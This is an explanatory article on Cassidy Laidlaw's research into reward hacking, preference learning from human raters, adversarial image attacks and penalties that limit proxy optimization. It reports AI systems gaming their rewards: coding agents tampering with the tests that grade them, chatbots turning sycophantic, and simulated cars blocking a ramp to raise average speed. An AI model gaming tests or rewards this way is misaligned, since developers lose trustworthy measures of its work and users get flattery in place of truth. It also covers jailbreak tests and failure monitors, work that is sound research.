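# Cassidy Laidlaw's research on reward hacking, preference learning and assistance games

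## Laidlaw's career, the basic ideas, and the early work on adversarial examples

Cassidy Laidlaw is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how AI systems infer what people want and what goes wrong when they optimize a flawed estimate of it. Much of this work is about reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed a formal definition of reward hacking and a way to limit it. Laidlaw has also worked on assistance games, in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows at the start. In *Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (2024), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues trained an assistant, AssistanceZero, that helped simulated people more than did assistants trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without planning. Other papers are about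 learning preferences from people who err and disagree, and about why deep reinforcement learning succeeds on some problems and fails on others.

Laidlaw studied computer science and mathematics at the University of Maryland from 2014 to 2018 and began a PhD at Berkeley in autumn 2020, advised by Stuart Russell, whose group there is the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI's *Our People* page lists Laidlaw's interests as human-AI cooperation, learning human preferences and robustness in machine learning, and mentions a National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate Fellowship. Nearly all of Laidlaw's research is joint work. ML Anthology's *Laidlaw, Cassidy* page has 22 entries, including workshop versions, and Dragan co-authored most of those from 2022 on.

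Laidlaw was still at Berkeley in May 2026, when Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, including Laidlaw and Dragan, released the preprint *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained safety classifiers for chatbots on data that left out several known kinds of misbehaviour, and found that the classifiers often failed to catch those kinds. Adding detectors for unfamiliar text raised the average share of failures caught from 39% to 45%.

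### A chatbot trained on ratings

Most of these papers use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving scores. Suppose a company wants a chatbot that gives truthful and useful answers. The chatbot is a *policy*, a rule giving the probability of each action an agent may take in each situation. Here the situation is the conversation so far, and the action is the next answer. A *reward* is a number that scores what the policy does, and training changes the policy so that it collects more reward.

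The company would like to train on the *true reward*, a score that fully captures what it and its users want. Nobody can write that score down, because it would have to cover accuracy, tact, the user's long-term interests and much else for every possible question. So the company trains on a *proxy reward*, a written or learned substitute.

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to sample questions, and the developers train a language model to imitate them. This produces a passable chatbot, but its quality depends on the examples, and people find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters therefore pick the better of two answers to the same question. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score. This score is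 the proxy, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

Going from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, which for a choice between two options gives the Bradley-Terry formula. If answer *a* has utility u(a) to the rater and answer *b* has utility u(b), then

P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

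If u(a) = 2 and u(b) = 1, the rater picks *a* with probability e^2 / (e^2 + e^1), which is about 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. If the gap is three points instead of one, the probability rises to 95%. Adding the same amount to both utilities doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap. Training the reward model means looking for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

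The formula allows for mistakes, since the rater in the example picks the worse answer 27% of the time. But it treats the mistakes as independent, so an error on one comparison does not change the chance of an error on another. Under that assumption, collecting more ratings reduces the effect of the mistakes. Three independent raters who are each right 73% of the time will produce a correct majority about 82% of the time, and a large crowd will almost never produce a wrong one. More ratings will not correct a bias that the raters share, such as a preference for confident prose.

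With a reward model in hand, the developers still have to stop the chatbot from wandering off into strange text that happens to score well. The standard device is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is a charge for drifting from the starting model, here the SFT chatbot. Write π(answer) for the probability that the chatbot in training gives an answer, and π₀(answer) for the probability under the starting model. Training then maximizes the average of

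proxy reward − β × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)),

where β sets the size of the charge. If the starting model gave some answer 1% of the time and the new one gives it 8% of the time, the logarithm is log 8, or about 2.08. With β at 0.1, the answer has to earn 0.21 points of extra reward to pay for the change. A large β keeps the chatbot close to where it began, and a β of zero removes the restraint altogether.

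The maximizing algorithm is often proximal policy optimization (PPO). It samples answers, compares each one's score with a predicted score, and makes the answers that score higher than predicted more probable. The word "proximal" refers to a limit on how much the policy may change in one update. PPO learns only from the rewards of what it has sampled and does not plan ahead by searching through possible futures.

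Reward hacking occurs when a policy finds answers that score highly on the proxy but are poor by the true reward, even though the proxy was a reasonable guide to quality among the answers that people rated. For example, if raters tend to favour answers that agree with them, a chatbot can raise its score by flattering users and confirming their errors. Feng and colleagues cite earlier findings that training on user feedback can produce this behaviour, known as sycophancy. They also point to models that have reinforced users' psychosis.

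Laidlaw begins a recorded talk of April 2025, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, with the standard example of reward hacking, which predates chatbots. In a boat-racing game, the trained boat collects points instead of finishing laps. People had recognized such cases by eye ("you kind of know it when you see it"), so Laidlaw wanted a formal definition. Reward hacking also occurs in current systems. Taylor, Chua and colleagues point out in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) that coding agents in real training runs have learned to tamper with the tests that grade them instead of writing correct code.

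The term "reward hacking" also has a second use. Azarbal, writing on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes exploiting a badly specified reward during training from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task it is given in the conversation. The coding agents arguably do both. Laidlaw's definition concerns exploiting a flawed reward.

### Changing every pixel by the same rule

Laidlaw's first work on machine learning safety, at Maryland, was about image classifiers, not reinforcement learning. An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong, such as a picture that still looks like a cat to a person but that the classifier labels a truck. A defence ought to cover every alteration that a person would not notice. No formula describes that set, so researchers had mostly used simple distances between images as a stand-in. The L∞ distance is the largest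 change to any one pixel value, and the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A *threat model* is the set of alterations that an attacker may use, such as all those that change no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, NeurIPS 2019) describes a class of attacks that the usual additive approach leaves out. An additive attack adds a separate amount to each pixel, turning (x₁, …, xₙ) into (x₁ + δ₁, …, xₙ + δₙ). The amounts have to be tiny or the picture fills with visible noise. A functional attack applies one function to every pixel and gives (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)). Pixels that had the same colour still match afterwards, so edges and shading survive, and the change can be much larger before anyone notices it.

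ReColorAdv, their version for images, treats each colour as a point in a three-dimensional space and applies a function that moves the points. The attack defines this function on a grid of colours and interpolates between them. A constraint caps how far any colour can move, and a penalty discourages moving similar colours in different directions, so that if the greens get lighter, the yellow-greens do too. An optimizer adjusts the grid until the classifier makes a mistake. In ordinary red-green-blue coordinates, the cap was about 25 steps out of 255, three times the usual limit. The attack worked better, and was harder to see, in a colour space built so that distances match perceived differences.

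Laidlaw and Feizi also proved that combining the two kinds of attack can produce images that neither can produce alone. For example, suppose an image has two grey pixels, both of brightness 0.5. The functional attack can darken or lighten the whole image by up to 10%, and the additive attack can change each pixel by up to 0.03. Together, they can darken both pixels to 0.45 and then raise the first to 0.48. The additive attack couldn't do this alone because the second pixel has changed by 0.05. Nor could the functional attack, because it applies the same function to every pixel and so would keep the two pixels equal.

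For the main experiment, they used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and a network that classified 92.2% of unaltered test images correctly. They attacked it with ReColorAdv, an additive L∞ attack, a spatial attack called StAdv that shifts pixels, and every combination of the three. They then repeated the attacks on networks that had undergone *adversarial training*, or training on attacked images with the correct labels.

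ReColorAdv cut the undefended network's accuracy to 3.0%, while the ordinary additive attack cut it to zero. Training against ReColorAdv raised accuracy under that attack to 45.8%, but the same network reached only 5.7% against the additive attack and 3.6% against StAdv. Oddly, training against the additive attack gave better protection against ReColorAdv (50.6%) than training against ReColorAdv itself. Even a network trained against all three attacks together kept only 3.6% accuracy when it faced them combined, the lowest figure the pair knew of for an adversarially trained network. TRADES, a leading defence at the time, kept 53.6% accuracy against the additive attack it was designed for, but only 5.7% against the combination. Converting the images to greyscale did not protect the network either.

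### Training against a learned measure of similarity

A defender who keeps adding attacks to the training set still cannot include one that nobody has thought of yet. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020, published at ICLR 2021), Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi tried to train against all imperceptible attacks at once, using a neural network to approximate human perception.

They used an existing measure, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). LPIPS passes each image x through an image-recognition network, normalizes the activations from the network's layers and joins them into one long vector φ(x). The distance between two images is the straight-line distance between their vectors, d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂. An attack is allowed if d between the original and altered images stays below a bound ε, however much the individual pixels change.

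To check the measure against human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed pairs of images to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked whether the two were the same. Each image appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank between them. They gathered about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. When the images were identical, workers called them different 4.1% of the time. LPIPS computed with AlexNet, an older network, had a correlation of 0.94 with these judgements. The correlation is between averages for each attack, so it supports using LPIPS to compare kinds of attack more than to predict how people will see a single picture.

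Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) has two nested steps. For each training image, an inner search looks for the altered image within the bound ε on which the classifier does worst. The outer step adjusts the classifier to do better on that image. The inner search uses a faster version of the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), which the same paper introduced. LPA alters an image to raise the classifier's error, with a penalty for any distance beyond ε. The network that measures distance can be a separate one, such as AlexNet, or the classifier being trained.

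The experiments tested whether PAT would protect against attacks not used in training. ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, was tested with five attacks: L∞, L2, StAdv, ReColorAdv and one that manipulates JPEG compression. The strictest score, union accuracy, counts an image only if the classifier classifies it correctly under all five.

| Training method (ImageNet-100) | Unaltered images | All five attacks (union) | Average over attacks not trained on | LPA |
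|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Against L∞ | 81.7% | 0.5% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| Against L2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| PAT, distance from the classifier itself | 72.6% | 32.5% | 46.4% | 2.4% |
| PAT, distance from AlexNet | 75.7% | 25.5% | 44.7% | 1.6% |

Union accuracy of 32.5% against 12.3% is a large gain for a method that was not trained on any of the five attacks. The margin was smaller on CIFAR-10, where it was practical for Laidlaw and colleagues to train a rival model on all the test attacks, always using the most damaging one. The rival reached 21.4%. PAT reached 21.9% or 27.8%, depending on the distance network, in about a quarter of the training time, but the better version classified only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84.0% for the rival and 94.8% for an ordinary network. Models trained on a single attack also still did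 better than PAT against some attacks. Against L∞ alone, training on L∞ gave 49.0% on CIFAR-10, while PAT gave about 30%.

PAT extended protection to several known families of attack, but it did not make classifiers robust to imperceptible changes in general, which was the original aim. LPA searches under the same sort of perceptual bound that PAT trains against, yet it still reduced the best ImageNet-100 classifier's accuracy to 2.4% (last column of the table).

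Defences against a single fixed attack have since improved a good deal. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 adversarially trained models, and the most robust on CIFAR-10 had 75.28% accuracy under the standard L∞ attack and 93.6% on unaltered images. Unforeseen and mixed attacks remain hard to defend against. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) found that PAT-style training was weak against attacks outside its training, and that cleaning up images before classification worked better. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, still describe robustness to several kinds of attack at once as "a fundamental challenge".

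## Learning preferences from people who err and disagree

The Boltzmann formula assumes that people's mistakes are independent, but people have habits and blind spots, and different raters want different things. In papers from 2021 to 2025, Laidlaw and co-authors studied what a system can still learn from such people and what the usual methods learn instead.

### Close calls and obvious cases

Laidlaw and Russell's *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies inverse decision theory, which uses a person's yes-or-no decisions to infer how they weigh two kinds of mistake. Its running example is an emergency-room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a patient who isn't having one incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat one who is incurs a loss of 1 − c, where c lies between 0 and 1. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the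 expected loss is (1 − q)c with treatment and q(1 − c) without it, so treatment is better whenever q is above c. A doctor who minimizes expected loss therefore treats every patient whose probability reaches the threshold c, and an observer who finds that threshold knows how the doctor weighs the two mistakes.

Suppose the threshold is 0.3, so the doctor considers a missed heart attack about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as bad as a needless treatment. If two patients have heart attack probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, the doctor treats only the second. Almost any other doctor would do the same, so the threshold could still be nearly anywhere. If the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.35, the doctor again treats only the second patient, but now the observer can infer that the threshold lies between those numbers. This means the doctor considers a missed heart attack between 1.9 and 3 times as bad as a needless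 treatment.

The number of decisions an observer needs depends on how many are close calls. To find the threshold to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see

log(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p is roughly the density of cases near the threshold. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p is 1, and 74 decisions locate the threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738. Laidlaw and Russell proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. When every case is certain, no number of decisions is enough. Earlier researchers had expected uncertainty to make preferences harder to infer.

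The result also extends to doctors who decide badly in a consistent way. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who knows this can calculate the probability of a heart attack from those two readings alone, then infer the threshold as before, using the same number of decisions. An observer who doesn't know which readings the doctor uses can still recover the threshold under a further technical condition, but the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

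These results are theoretical, and they rely on the demanding assumption that the observer knows how likely each patient was to be ill given the evidence. They also assume that people minimize expected loss, which behavioural economists have long disputed.

### Predicting a habit

The doctor makes one decision at a time. When a person acts repeatedly, their past behaviour should help predict what they do next, but under Boltzmann rationality it doesn't if the goal is known, because errors are assumed to be independent. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. Boltzmann rationality treats these as four separate mistakes and still predicts route B for the fifth day.

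Their alternative assumes that people choose a whole policy, and that better policies are exponentially more likely. Before seeing any behaviour, the model gives each policy π a probability proportional to exp(k × J(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward and k sets how close to optimal people are assumed to be. After each observed action, the model uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the policies that would have produced it.

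A made-up example with two policies shows the difference. Under the first, a person takes route B 90% of the time, and under the second, route A 90% of the time. The policies have starting probabilities of 80% and 20%, so the forecast for route A on the first day is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 26%. It rises to 65% after one day on route A and to about 90% after four. With a model that assumes independent errors, the forecast would stay at 26%.

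A real task has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximated the distribution with a neural network. The network takes the current situation and a vector of random numbers, and each vector makes it follow a different policy. Training favours high reward and variety among the policies. A second network estimates the variety by trying to tell these policies from random ones. To make predictions, they sampled 50,000 policies, recorded one game played by each, and trained a sequence model to predict the next action from all the earlier ones. None of this requires data from people if the goal is known.

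The main test was Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The new model predicted the recorded actions of real players in three kitchens nearly as well as behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning trained on other people's games in the same kitchens. Boltzmann rationality did no better than random guessing, partly because players stood still most of the time. When those idle moments were removed, it did better but was still less accurate than the other two models.

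Laidlaw and Dragan also used each human model to train an artificial partner. Partners trained with the new model scored higher in every kitchen than those trained with Boltzmann rationality, and came close to those trained with a behaviour-cloned human. But they were playing with a simulated person, and a partner that could remember the person's earlier actions did about as well as one that couldn't, so the better scores are weak evidence that adapting to someone's habits helps. The prediction results are stronger. They also matter for inferring goals, because a model that cannot explain people's behaviour even when given their goal will probably infer the wrong goal when it has to work it out from their behaviour.

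### How a reward model counts votes

Chatbot developers pool comparisons from many raters, so the comparisons deviate from any single utility function because raters disagree as well as because they make mistakes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) treat both as *hidden context* in *Distributional Preference Learning* (ICLR 2024). Hidden context is anything that affects people's feedback but is not given to the model that learns from it, such as who the rater is, what instructions the rater had, or a passing error of judgement.

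Their main theorem is that standard preference learning on such data produces a reward model that ranks options by Borda count, a quantity from an old voting rule. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison against an option drawn at random from the full set. The set includes the option itself, and that comparison counts as an even chance.

The proof uses the fact that, once training has found the best-fitting scores, each option's predicted wins against all the others add up to its actual wins, apart from a small correction for regularization. Predicted wins rise with the score, so an option that wins more often overall must have a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give any option any score. Rajkumar and Agarwal published a similar result, without hidden context, in 2014.

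The paper's example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Should it mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students? Say that 80% of the users who give feedback come from high-income families and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about a grant they can't get, while the other 20% gain 10 units. (The units are only for illustration.) Mentioning the grant has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, against zero for leaving it out. But it wins only 20% of comparisons, so the Borda counts are

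- mention the grant: (0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.35
- leave it out: (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65.

The reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave out the grant. It would do so even if the grant were worth 10,000 units to the poorer students, because a comparison records only which answer someone preferred, not by how much.

Borda count can differ from majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three options. 60% of people value a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values c at 2. Option a has the highest expected utility, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. Yet b has the higher Borda count, 0.60 against 0.57, because 90% of people prefer it to c. Without c, a comes first. The ranking of two answers can thus depend on which other answers the raters saw.

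Even a better algorithm could not, in general, recover expected utility from the same comparisons. Suppose option a is worth 0 to everybody. In one population, b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, an average of +1. In a second population, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between a and b, so they produce the same data, and any ranking an algorithm gives will be wrong for one of them.

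The two rankings agree when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, as when raters misjudge all answers by similar amounts. The grant example breaks this condition because opinions vary far more about one answer than about the other. Expected utility is not always the better target, though. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the poorer students here but could protect everyone from a few fanatics. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over deep support.

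Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much this can reduce average utility. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. In their model, each user's choices follow a personal Boltzmann formula, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a number k that sets how strongly choices depend on utilities. This makes the problem easier than in the example of the two populations, because people who barely care choose less consistently, so the data contain some information about how strongly people feel.

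Even so, if each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about k/2. At k = 5, a user picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, and the best possible guarantee is about 39% of the achievable average. RLHF has a distortion of at least about k, and its distortion can grow exponentially with k when training must also keep the chatbot close to its starting model. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no rival would beat in more than half of comparisons, stays at about k/2. These figures are worst cases over all possible populations, and real users may lose much less.

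Borda counting also gives raters a reason to lie. Suppose five raters each rank three answers, and an answer gets one point each time a rater places it above another. Three raters rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If the first three falsely rank C above B, then B drops to 4 points, C rises to 5, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues take this weakness from voting theory and do not show that paid raters exploit it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines training methods under which no rater can expect to gain by misreporting.

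### Learning a range of utilities

If a single score hides disagreement, a reward model can output a range. In *distributional preference learning* (DPL), the model gives each answer a distribution of possible utilities, meant to show how the answer's value varies with the hidden context. The simpler form is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. When a rater prefers answer a to answer b, the training loss is

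−log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With means of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.5, the model predicts that a will win 92% of the time. If σ(a) is 3 instead, the prediction falls to 63%. The model can therefore account for split opinions by widening a distribution as well as by moving the means together. A second, categorical form spreads probability over ten evenly spaced utility values.

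DPL also measures how much hidden context a dataset contains. The measure, r², is the variance of mean utility across answers divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance in utility within answers. A value near 1 means that the text of the answers accounts for nearly all the variation in utility, and hidden context for very little.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset. Raters had judged some of its comparisons by which answer was more helpful and others by which was less harmful, and a reward model trained on all of them is not told which standard applied. At first the models could guess the standard from the prompt, so the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. With the mean-and-variance form, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness data alone and 0.77 on harmlessness data alone, and fell to 0.53 on the combined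 set. With the categorical form, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. So r² did detect the hidden context that the team had strengthened, but its level depends heavily on the form of the model, so a single value is hard to interpret without a comparison.

They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Many of these work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. For each of 187 such prompts, they checked whether each reward model scored a safe response or a jailbroken one higher. The risk-averse versions score an answer by the 0.01 quantile of its distribution, the value its utility would fall below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution this is μ − 2.33σ, so an answer loses points when judging it by helpfulness and by harmlessness would give different scores.

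| Reward model | Training data | Prefers jailbroken response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, risk-averse | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, risk-averse | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

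DPL alone did not help. Both forms scored the jailbroken response higher more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from the risk aversion, which DPL makes possible. In the best case, it reduced wrong choices from 47 to 25 out of 187, while helpfulness accuracy was two percentage points lower than with standard training. The experiment tested reward models, not chatbots trained on them. During training, a chatbot may find answers that exploit a reward model in ways a fixed set of responses can't reveal.

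Risk aversion also suits some kinds of disagreement better than others. A risk-averse system would still leave out the Pell Grant advice, because the low end of that answer's distribution is the −1 from the richer students, which is worse than the zero for leaving it out. In that case, DPL would be useful mainly as a warning that opinions differ, which someone could then investigate.

### What the spread means, and what to do with it

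Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that comparisons alone leave much about these distributions undetermined, since doubling every mean and standard deviation doesn't change any predicted choice. Doubling also preserves the ranking of answers by a low quantile, but it changes the size of the scores, which matters when training weighs them against a KL penalty. Their method adds two rough labels per answer, for whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If an answer clears a bar at 0 with probability 84% and a bar at 1 with probability 50%, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1. On four datasets where raters disagreed, this improved both the reward models and the chatbots trained on them with PPO, a step the original DPL experiments didn't take. The extra labels came from other reward models and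 from language models acting as judges.

A wide distribution can also mean different things. If raters split evenly between two answers, half may firmly prefer each one, everyone may be guessing, or no one may have a preference and the form forces a choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous either-or labels cannot distinguish these cases. Asking each rater twice helps, because raters with firm preferences repeat their earlier answers, while raters who are guessing contradict themselves half the time. An option to abstain then separates guessing from having no preference. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reached a related result, that most practical estimators cannot use anonymous data to recover how much preferences vary, and that paired labels from the same rater avoid this problem. Developers who want to know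 why their raters disagree therefore need to collect more than anonymous either-or labels.

A normal distribution has only one peak, so it poorly represents a population split into two camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that can output distributions with several peaks, and finds that it does so more often for answers on which human raters disagree.

Other researchers have abandoned the single reward model. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a set of reward functions in which, for each pair of answers, the share of functions that prefer one answer matches the share of people who do. The method doesn't require knowing who the raters were. In the college example, about one function in five would favour mentioning the grant, and a chatbot trained on such a function would mention it. Someone would still have to decide which students get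 which chatbot. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims instead at a policy that reflects each group's share of the population.

### Correcting the examples instead

Sometimes raters agree about what they want but judge it badly, which becomes more likely as tasks get harder. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, imitated this by having small language models, or people under time pressure, supply both the example answers and the comparisons for training larger models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the examples still worked fairly well, and the larger models outperformed the small ones that had taught them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, then added little or nothing. With unreliable comparisons, DPO needed a heavy KL penalty to avoid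 learning the raters' errors, but the penalty also kept it from unlearning the mistakes in the examples. Iterative label refinement instead uses the comparisons to correct the examples. It trains one model on each half of the examples and has each model write new answers for the half it hasn't seen. The rater chooses between the old and new answers, up to 15% of the examples change per round, and a fresh model is trained on the result. This method outperformed DPO on mathematics, database code and safe instruction-following, and in a study where workers had a minute or two to write each answer and up to a minute for each comparison. Replacing examples without asking the rater made the models worse, so even unreliable comparisons helped. Ye and colleagues did not test PPO with a separate reward model, and their human raters were fairly reliable at comparing answers even when hurried, so the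 study with people tested only a mild version of the problem.

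## A definition of reward hacking and a way to limit it

Better preference learning makes reward models more accurate but not perfect, and hand-written rewards are also flawed. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) studies how to optimize a flawed proxy without making things worse. It first defines reward hacking, which requires deciding what makes a proxy reasonable and how bad the result must be. Training a chatbot on the negative of the true reward would produce terrible answers, but people wouldn't call that reward hacking because the score was never a sensible guide to quality. If training on a reasonable proxy leads a chatbot to write gibberish, that is a clear case of reward hacking, but mediocre answers may not be.

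### What makes a proxy reasonable

An earlier definition, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), set a very high standard. A proxy is *unhackable* only if no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot doesn't choose rooms at random.

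Once policies can be random, even that proxy can be hacked. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom half the time. The first has the higher proxy reward (0.6 against 0.5) but the lower true reward (0.6 against 1.5). Skalse and colleagues proved that if all random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. They called their definition conservative and suggested that later work look for proxies that are safe in some approximate sense.

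Laidlaw and colleagues use a weaker standard that considers only how the proxy performs on ordinary behaviour. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The designer wants short commutes but uses average speed as the proxy. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed is a reasonable proxy.

The *reference policy* represents this ordinary behaviour. In the traffic case, it imitates a standard model of human driving. Every policy has an *occupancy measure*, the discounted distribution of states and actions that it visits, in which later steps count for less. A policy's average reward depends only on how often it visits each state and action and on the reward there. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward, over states and actions drawn from the reference policy's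 occupancy measure, is some r above zero:

r = average of [(proxy − its mean) / its standard deviation] × [(true − its mean) / its standard deviation].

The two rewards can differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy never reaches.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy. In the traffic simulator, the trained cars stopped on the on-ramp, which kept others from merging. Average speed rose because highway traffic moved faster, but the drivers on the ramp waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,400.

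The definition also covers learned rewards. If a reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then the correlation r is at least 1 − ε. For example, if the error is 20% of the variance, r is at least 0.8. The error is measured against the true reward, however, and a model can fit people's ratings closely while still reproducing the effects of hidden context.

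### A lower bound on the true reward

The main theorem limits how much harm a correlated proxy can do to a policy that stays near the reference:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Both gains are improvements over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how much the new policy's occupancy measure, μ, differs from the reference policy's, μ₀. It is the sum of (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀ over all states and actions. For example, if the reference policy splits its time evenly between two situations and the new policy splits it 75 to 25, the divergence is 0.25²/0.5 + 0.25²/0.5 = 0.25.

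Suppose r is 0.8, χ² is 0.25 and the proxy gain is 0.4. The square root is √(0.36 × 0.25) = 0.3, so the true reward must rise by at least (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.125 standard deviations. If r is 0.3 instead, the square root is 0.48, which is more than the proxy gain, so the true reward is not guaranteed to rise and may fall.

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and defines D as the rescaled proxy minus r times the rescaled true reward. Under the reference policy, D has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Moving to the new policy changes the average of D by the sum of D × (μ − μ₀). Multiplying and dividing each term by √μ₀ and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that this sum is at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². The sum also equals the rescaled proxy gain minus r times the rescaled true gain, so rearranging the inequality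 gives the theorem.

Better proxies allow larger guaranteed gains, even though the factor 1/r is larger for worse proxies. The same inequality limits the proxy gain to √χ², so the guaranteed gain is at most √χ² × (1 − √(1 − r²)) / r, which increases with r. In the example, where √χ² is 0.5, this limit is 0.25 for r = 0.8 and about 0.08 for r = 0.3.

Dropping the terms that don't depend on the new policy leaves an objective for training:

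proxy reward − λ × √χ², with λ = σ × √(1 − r²),

where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. A better proxy needs a smaller penalty.

### Similar actions, different states

RLHF already penalizes drift from the starting model, but the penalty uses KL divergence and compares the actions that the two policies would take in the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend changing both the divergence and what it compares.

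Their example for the first change is a simulator in which a policy gives insulin to a diabetes patient. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step takes almost the same actions, but the shortfalls add up and the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range. A penalty on actions stays small, while a penalty on occupancy measures increases as the patient spends time at unusual glucose levels.

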